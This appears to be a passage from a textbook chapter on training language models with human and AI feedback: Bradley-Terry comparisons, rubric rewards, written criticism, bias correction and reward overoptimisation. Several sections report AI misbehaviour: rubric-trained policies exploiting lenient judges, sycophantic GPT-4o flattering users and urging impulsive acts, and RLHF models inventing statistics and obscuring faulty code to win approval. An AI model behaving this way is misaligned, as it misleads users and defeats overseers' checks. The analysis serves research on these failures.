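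Human comparisons are still clearly useful where written criteria conflict. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) is about AI agents that operate a computer and have to repair harm. Raters and a language model can follow the same list of criteria for a good repair plan, but how much each criterion matters depends on the situation. The language model's weighting is a guess, whereas a reward model can learn the weights from people's choices between plans. The system then uses the reward model to pick a plan. At the bank, officers might all want letters to be complete and brief, and their comparisons would show which quality they give up when they can't have both.

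### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single scale of value underlies everyone's choices. If 73% of raters prefer letter A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it predicts that 88% prefer A to C. But raters might choose A over B for its clarity, B over C for its tact, and C over A for its brevity, and no set of rewards can reproduce all three preferences. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) notes that training still largely optimises single scores that summarise many aims, which leaves practitioners with little idea what models learn from their data.

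The scale also doesn't distinguish a weak preference that everyone shares from strong preferences that conflict. Suppose 60% of officers always choose the brief letter and 40% always choose the detailed one. The fitted gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, the same as if every officer slightly preferred the brief one. If the starting model writes both equally often, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes the brief letter 98% of the time.

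Kim and colleagues question whether a choice reveals a reward at all. They argue that people often compare an output with what could have happened instead, so a choice may reflect regret about a missed alternative. Their method builds this idea into the training objective and did better than existing methods on mathematical reasoning and human preference data.

The standard loss also assumes that raters err independently and that errors become rarer as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, fewer than 1% of choices should go to the worse letter. People also make careless mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters chose at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95%. Shared mistakes are more serious, because if all the officers tend to favour longer letters, additional comparisons will reinforce that bias in the reward model. Comparisons from one ranking aren't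 independent either. When Ouyang and colleagues treated them as independent and shuffled them together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

Finally, the rewards are worth pursuing only if raters can tell which output is better. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that ignoring raters' systematic biases can lead to poor conclusions about what those raters want. Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters could only infer the intent behind prompts that customers had written. An officer who compares two refusal letters without opening the loan file can judge their tone, but not which one gives the real reason for the refusal.

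## Written feedback, principles and rubrics

An officer who compares two refusal letters supplies at most one bit of information, and less if her choice was predictable. When a reward model correctly assigns an 88% probability to one choice, learning what she chose adds 0.53 bits on average. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that such a signal contains very little information about what went wrong in an answer or how to fix it. People can supply more by criticising an answer, marking its separate steps, or writing down the standard it should meet. But training still needs a way to turn this feedback into changes to the model.

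### One medical answer under three kinds of feedback

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical questions such as how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is far too acidic) in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The dataset's reference answer is only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

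Suppose a model writes answer A, which calculates the 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq in one sentence, with no calculation or reason. A doctor comparing them prefers B. The reward model correctly learns to score B above A, but it could do so by learning that short answers are better. To rule that out, it would need other comparisons in which the safer answer is longer.

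The doctor could instead write a criticism of A: "The calculation is right, but giving the full amount at once is dangerous. Start with about 150 mEq and explain why." The criticism identifies the mistake, the correction and the part worth keeping. The model can use it to write answer C, which keeps the calculation, gives the smaller dose and explains the reason.

A rubric states the standard as separate items with weights. The dataset's rubric for this question has seven items, and four of them are enough to show how it works:

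| Item | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | no | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.47** | **0.29** | **1.00** |

The reward is the weighted share of the items that the answer meets:

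$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge, usually a language model, finds that answer $y$ meets the item and 0 otherwise.

With these four items, the dangerous answer A gets a higher reward than the safe answer B, because correct arithmetic makes up for the wrong dose. Multiplying the whole reward by the dose item would solve this by giving A zero. But the rubric's author has to think of that in advance, whereas the doctor who compared A with B chose correctly without a rule.

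### Training on a criticism

Training on written criticism usually works like this:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A person, a program or another model criticises the answer.
3. The model revises its answer with the criticism in its prompt.
4. Training makes the revision more likely as an answer to the original question, without the criticism.

The last step is necessary because users want a good first answer. When Song and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the whole exchange, the revisions improved but the first answers hardly did.

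*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) used the method to teach summarisation. Fine-tuning on the revisions worked better than fine-tuning on summaries written by people, even though the human summaries were of higher quality. The paper suggests that the revisions are easier for a model to learn to produce because a model wrote them. In a controlled test, only models with 175 billion parameters could follow the criticism accurately, but much smaller models can now revise text usefully.

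Song and colleagues weight each revision by how much better it is than the first attempts. The update follows

$$\big(R(x_0, y_1) - b_0\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the question, $y_1$ the revision, $R$ its reward, and $b_0$ the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four revisions are. Each revision then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average of the revisions instead, a common choice in reinforcement learning, would give every revision a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from criticism that always worked. In a second method, the model also learns to predict the criticism. Song and colleagues report that both methods beat strong alternatives on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

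*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) derives a training signal for every token from written feedback. It compares the model's next-token predictions with and without the feedback in the prompt, then trains the model to make the better-informed predictions without seeing the feedback. In answer A, the criticism would make "150" more likely than "780" in the recommendation but should barely affect the predictions for the arithmetic. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a policy directly on the feedback given to answers, without numerical rewards.

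The doctor who criticised answer A would not normally see the revision before the model trains on it. If the model corrected the dose but dropped the calculation, it would learn both changes.

### Marks on separate steps

Answer A states the formula, calculates 780 mEq and recommends the full dose. Only the recommendation is wrong, but a low reward for the whole answer makes all three steps less likely. If a rater marks the steps separately, training can keep the first two.

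As with comparisons, a second model usually learns from the raters' marks. It estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct, and one way to score the whole solution is to multiply these probabilities. For example, estimates of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 give a score of about 0.09, and the low third estimate means that the third step is probably wrong.

Gunjal and colleagues note that step-level labels give denser guidance but are expensive to collect. If a program can check the final answer, developers can estimate the labels by having the model finish the solution many times from each step. If 80% of attempts succeed after step two but only 5% after step three, step three probably contains the mistake. No program can check a treatment recommendation, so the medical question would still need a doctor or an AI judge.

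Marking steps also makes the written reasoning part of what training rewards, so the warning from Korbak and colleagues applies here.

### Principles applied by an AI judge

People cannot criticise millions of answers, but they can write principles for a language model to apply. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes it as using language models to generate both fine-tuning and preference data from a list of human-written principles.

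A model generates fine-tuning data by criticising its own answer against a principle, such as "Do not recommend treatment that could endanger the patient", and then revising it. A model generates preference data by choosing which of two answers fits a principle better. These choices replace the raters' comparisons in training the reward model.

The people who write the standard no longer decide individual cases. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 rubric items each, and they sampled 16 answers per question. Grading every item separately would take about 2.4 million judgements for one pass through the data, and the judge has to interpret phrases such as "a clear recommendation" each time. Different raters might misread a phrase in different ways, so some of their errors would cancel out, but a single judge is likely to repeat the same misreading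 wherever the phrase occurs, and the policy can exploit it.

Written standards also have an advantage over comparisons, because anyone can read them, object to them and have the judge regrade the same answers under a new version. But the usefulness of a general principle depends heavily on what the judge knows. The principle about endangering patients helps with answer A only if the judge recognises that 780 mEq in four hours is dangerous. A rubric written for that question supplies that knowledge.

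### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, with several kinds of grading. They tested the results on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer, for a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, for a score from 1 to 10 | 31.7% |
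| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In all three rubric conditions, the judge read the items and gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. In a separate comparison, a generic list of criteria used for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question. The table suggests that experts don't have to write the rubric themselves if they supply a good answer from which a model can derive it.

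These scores may overstate the improvement because the test, like the training, grades answers against a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the main HealthBench tests. A relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is better evidence that the models learned more than how to get high scores from that judge.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far a judge's approval can be trusted. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had three more capable models grade the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they took the items that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured

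$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited items that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited items}}$$

This rate rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. In a third of the cases across all runs, the judge had credited an answer that met only one part of a two-part item. For example, the answer might quote the bicarbonate formula without applying it. In another fifth, the judge had credited an answer that only addressed the right topic.

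Medical training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, solved only part of the problem. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but they preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to checking for errors or unwanted content, so a policy can earn most of the reward by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with rebalanced rubrics to confirm this, and all their judges were language models. Adding items about mistakes may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed such items from model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, possibly because models are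 poor at anticipating which mistakes matter.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without running three extra judges. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. This measure tracked the reference judges' rubric scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, but it cannot detect faults that the rubric omits.

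### Correcting the bias of AI labels

AI judges can also be biased when they compare whole answers. Some favour longer answers, the answer they see first, or answers from models like themselves. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a smaller set of human labels to estimate this bias and subtract it from the training loss:

$$\hat L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} \ell(\pi; \hat Z_i)}_{\text{many AI labels}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(\pi; \hat Z_i) - \ell(\pi; Z_i)\big]}_{\text{estimated bias}}$$

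Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair of answers, $\hat Z_i$ is the AI's choice, and $Z_i$ is the human choice. The $n$ pairs in the second sum have both labels. The weight $w_i$ corrects for differences between the models that wrote the two sets of answers and is 1 if the same model wrote both.

Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs from the same model, the judge picks the longer answer 68% of the time, but people pick it only 53% of the time. The estimated bias is 15 percentage points, so training proceeds as if people preferred the longer answer 55% of the time. Pooling all the labels would give 69%, because the 10,000 AI labels far outnumber the 500 human ones.

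The correction needs fewer human labels when the AI is more accurate. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the term due to having only $n$ human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI and people disagree. With 20% disagreement, 500 human labels make this term as small as 2,500 would if $\nu$ were 1.

For the main tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in existing datasets to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of the pairs. The figures show how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's output to a reference answer, at the lower of two randomness settings:

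| Training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the mixed labels | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| DPO with the correction | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO on all the correct labels | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The corrected version performs almost as well as training on five times as many correct labels, but the test is easier than the real problem because random flips affect long and short answers equally, unlike a judge that favours long ones. In a more realistic dialogue test, a small language model served as the biased judge and a larger one stood in for people. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when all the labels came from the larger model. These experiments don't include a DPO model trained only on the correct 20% of labels, so they don't show how much the AI labels contributed.

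### Comparing the forms at equal cost

A written criticism contains more information than a comparison, but it may also take longer to produce. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Raters took 419 seconds on average to compare two long answers, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, when they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and selected reasons. They evidently spent most of the time reading the question and the answers.

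An 8-billion-parameter model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version was paired with the one before it and treated as the preferred answer. People judged the resulting models on 40 new prompts. The model trained on these revisions had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for the one trained on ordinary comparisons. That gap corresponds to the first model winning 73% of the time, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 81%.

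The comparison was not perfectly matched, because only the revision-based model was first fine-tuned on the final rewrites. But that fine-tuning alone did not raise the rating, so it probably does not explain the gap. Standard DPO sometimes failed badly on the step-by-step revisions, so CH-Wang and colleagues had to use a variant designed for pairs of similar answers. They also caution that some intermediate revisions may not be improvements.

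Ye and Benton held the number of judgements constant instead of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 played the human expert and assessed short stories written by the small model Qwen3-8B. A copy of Qwen3-8B learned from these assessments to grade stories, and its grades then served as the reward. When the grader learned from the full written assessments, training matched the improvement possible with direct expert scores while using a third as many expert judgements. With up to 20 times fewer judgements, it achieved about 80% of that improvement.

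A grader that learned only from the expert's scores, on as much data as the most successful version, was much easier to exploit. With this grader, the expert's opinion of the stories began to fall within 200 training steps of each update. Part of the difference may be due to the graders' design, since one wrote out its reasoning and the other produced only a number. But graders that saw the written comments without the scores did as well as those that saw both, which suggests that the comments contained most of the useful information. Writing such detailed assessments by hand would take an expert far longer than giving scores, so needing fewer judgements would not save time.

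*LILO* (2025) studies how to search for good settings using a person's feedback. It found that one written statement could be worth more than 8 to 16 comparisons, but warns that the effort each takes is hard to compare. Written feedback therefore has the clearest advantage when people have to read long answers anyway and can add short comments. The advantage is smaller when a comparison takes three to five seconds, as with Christiano and colleagues' video clips.

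### Standards that change as people judge

Fixing a rubric before training means assuming that the people who write it already know what they want. Shankar and colleagues observed that people's standards change as they look at a model's outputs, which they called criteria drift (recounted in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng, 2026). The doctor might begin with the four items on bicarbonate and then read a hundred answers that bury the dose under general warnings. She may now want the dose in the first sentence, which she would not have thought to ask for before.

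Drift isn't always an improvement, because someone who reads hundreds of padded answers may come to see padding as normal. So it would be wise for the doctor to record why she changed an item and check the new version against earlier answers.

Because of drift, scores from different versions of a rubric are comparable only if the judge grades the same answers under both. Drift also complicates the correction for AI bias, which assumes that the human labels express one stable preference. If the doctor labelled her pairs before she changed her mind, the correction would steer the model towards a standard she has given up.

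Lee and Kahng propose developing the standard and the test cases together. Their system suggests inputs that the current instructions may handle badly. The user marks and explains the failures, labels similar cases and revises the instructions. The system keeps every labelled case, so the user can check whether a revision has broken something that worked before. In a study with 16 participants, people who used the system wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets than people with a simpler tool.

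That system changes only a model's written instructions, which take seconds to revise and test. Changing a rubric during reinforcement learning is harder, because the policy has already adapted to the old version. In Ye and Benton's experiments, rewriting the rubric after the first round of training brought little further improvement, and overoptimisation was difficult to undo. People should therefore look at many outputs and revise the rubric before a long training run, although some behaviour they would object to may appear only during training.

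## When human judgements mislead training, and help for the people who judge

The doctor can revise her rubric once she notices that it rewards padding, but she may not notice, or she may like the padding. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards whatever earns approval, including approval that people or reward models give by mistake. The fault can lie in the reward model, which copies people's judgements imperfectly, or in the people themselves, who may share a bias, want different things or be unable to check the work.

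### Overoptimisation

Suppose the bank's reward model scores each refusal letter as its true quality plus an independent error. If quality and error both follow bell curves with the same variance, a letter that scores 4 points above average will on average be only 2 points better. Choosing letters by their scores favours lucky errors as much as good writing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

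$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

where $s$ is the score, $q$ the quality and $e$ the error. If the error varied three times as much as the quality, the same 4-point lead would be worth only 1 point.

Under this rule the letters are worse than their scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better letter. The rule therefore can't explain why real quality often falls while the score keeps rising. That happens only if the scores overrate letters by more as the policy moves away from ordinary ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that learned to score apologies highly. In ordinary letters an apology may well accompany tact, but a policy can raise its score by apologising in every sentence.

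Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of the effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from its choices. The team then optimised against the small models' scores in two ways and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. One way was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, following the curves

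$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain in quality peaks at 1 when the bank picks the best of about 150 letters, and falls to 0.75 when it picks the best of 22,000. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

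Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Perhaps surprisingly, a larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

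The standard defence is the penalty on divergence in the training objective, but in these experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty were no better than policies trained without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If the result holds, using the penalty doesn't remove the need to know when to stop.

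DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues found no neat law for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as picking the best of many answers whose qualities follow a bell curve, and prove that the gain over the starting model can't exceed

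$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $K$ the divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence helps only until $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$. Past that point the comparisons no longer contain enough information to tell better answers from worse ones. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only 0.69 more divergence.

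Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The best achievable gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ clearly did not fit. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with policies that go through training.

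*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to average several reward models. In the opening example, averaging four models with independent errors would cut the variance of the error to a quarter, and a letter with a 4-point lead would then be 3.2 points better instead of 2. But models that learn from the same comparisons tend to share errors, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's current outputs is a more direct remedy, as Christiano and colleagues found with Pong.

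In both sets of experiments, the gold model is right by definition. The experiments measure how badly a reward model copies the gold model, so they can't show what happens when the gold model is wrong too.

### Agreement, length and confidence

Collecting more comparisons can't correct a bias that the raters share. The best-studied bias of this kind is a preference for agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. They found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In another study the paper reviews, models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.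 An advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide which side was right.

However, agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's grades matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers applied the grader to three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, judged by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, judged by visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, judged by people from five countries.

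| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference | Difference when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, both answers agreed equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This casts doubt on the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

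Even a weak preference among raters can have a strong effect in training. Leaving out ties, people in HH-RLHF chose the answer that agreed more with the user 59% of the time. Suppose a reward model attributed this preference entirely to agreement, and the starting model agreed half the time. By the formula for the best policy under a divergence penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy would agree 97% of the time. A real reward model might instead learn that agreement is good only when the user is right, and whether it does matters more than the average preference.

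*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states the condition more exactly. Training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-reward answers. For example, a model might accept a customer's false claim in 20% of its answers overall but in 50% of its highest-scoring ones. Training favours those answers, so the model will accept the claim more often.

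Sycophancy may also have sources other than raters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also cites evidence of it in models that had no feedback training, though a later attempt didn't find it in OpenAI's models. Rubrics can cause it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement ended up about 3 percentage points higher than with rubrics that played down the same values. They had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce this effect, and values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. In 14 already trained models, placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average.

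Length and confidence are cruder shortcuts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive or long. It also cites a model that learned from votes on a question-and-answer website to write longer and worse answers. Developers can penalise length, but the 2024 study of DPO and similar methods found that this didn't cure overoptimisation and might worsen it. That makes sense if length is just the easiest of many shortcuts.

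### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that the model's memory of a user can sometimes make the problem worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

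The automatic tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model based on the positive results. The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured users' approval, which the model had partly been trained to win.

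OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a launch and treat problems with personality and behaviour as reasons to stop it. Its explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The feedback also came from users judging answers to their own questions. Paid raters, who judge other people's conversations, may have less reason to enjoy the flattery.

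### Biases that raters never asked for

Raters can also reinforce traits they don't care about. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies biased answers that raters prefer because the answers are better in other ways. A comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer, so the reward model gives higher scores for both the quality and the bias, and training amplifies both.

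The researchers deliberately built models whose biased answers tended to be better. When the biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, training did not amplify the bias. The study therefore shows that the mechanism works but does not show that it is common. Existing remedies did not fully remove the problem without making the answers worse. A rater's written reason would supply some of the missing information, but only if she had noticed the bias.

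### Raters who want different things

Even when raters share no bias, a single reward can serve some of them badly. In the earlier example of brief and detailed letters, the best policy wrote only 2% of its letters the way 40% of raters wanted.

Averaging doesn't always give the majority's preferred result, either. Suppose 60% of raters rank three letters A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the raters judge every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. The Bradley-Terry model then gives B the highest reward, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have come first. Developers can therefore unintentionally settle a disagreement between raters by choosing which letters to compare.

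One alternative is to tell the reward model who is judging. A separate reward for each group would let the bank write briefly to one group and in detail to the other. A reward for each individual needs more economy, since one person may supply only a few dozen comparisons. A common solution is

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi$ measures qualities such as brevity and formality and learns from everyone's comparisons, while $w_u$ is a short list of weights for rater $u$. If nobody recorded which group a rater belongs to, an algorithm can guess the groups, fit a reward to each, reassign the raters and repeat, much as the Dawid-Skene method alternates between labels and accuracies. It needs several comparisons from the same person, since one vote each can't separate opposed groups from a mild preference that everyone shares.

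When the bank must send everyone the same letter, modelling the groups only makes the choice visible. Suppose 80% of people prefer a formal letter and 20% a plain one:

| Letter | Reward for the 80% | Reward for the 20% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 2 | −2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Plain | −2 | 2 | −1.2 | −2 |
| Formal with a plain summary | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

Maximising the average reward selects the formal letter, and maximising the lowest reward selects the compromise. Both rules compare rewards between groups, but people's choices alone don't justify this because they determine only the differences between rewards within each group. The size of those differences doesn't reliably show how much a group cares, since a group whose members choose consistently gets large differences even if they care little. Someone has to decide how to put the groups' rewards on one scale, which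 is a question of fairness that more data won't settle.

There is some evidence that the choice of raters matters in practice. The last column of the table on agreement runs from +23.4 to −2.3, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters for this reason. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters, so the raters may not explain the range. The result with user profiles suggests that fitting a model to individuals is also risky, because a reward that captures what one person likes will also capture how much that person likes agreement.

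### Approval without correctness

The raters so far could see what they were choosing, but Wen and colleagues tested what happens when raters can't easily tell whether an answer is right. They used two tasks, answering questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and writing programs. For each task, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters, then trained it further with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on votes in Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had seen that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests.

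The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and they were paid more for being right. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
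|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, but the trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics, quoted selectively and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the earlier models had sometimes argued for one option and then ended with the other. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote, even though the judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and tested them slightly more. A probe that could reliably recognise a model with deliberately planted faults did hardly better than chance on these trained models.

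Wen and colleagues present this as the result of ordinary training practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that. They found that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the cut passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. A policy that can't find the right answer, trained with a reward model that can't recognise it, can learn little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original set-up, the trained model gave the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

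They then restored the full passages for both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting they tried, which used Chatbot Arena votes. They did not repeat the study with human judges.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team says that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that it deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people can't read a long reference text for every answer they judge.

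The critics have the stronger case that the set-up was unusual. The paper did not mention either limitation, and developers would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. But the critics go too far when they attribute the effect entirely to the missing text. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or its written reasoning must have played some part. The critics also accept that cut-off inputs, which affected roughly a third of the programming problems, probably don't explain most of the effect in programming.

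The narrower result that still holds is that a policy can learn to win approval without being right when the judge lacks the information to tell the difference. For short passages, giving the judge that information solves the problem. For a program of a hundred thousand lines, or a scientific argument that few people can follow, the information may not be enough, and judges need more help.

### AI critics

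A second model can help people judge an output by criticising it first. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2024 in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a model to point out problems in code, and people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring mistakes. The model also found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

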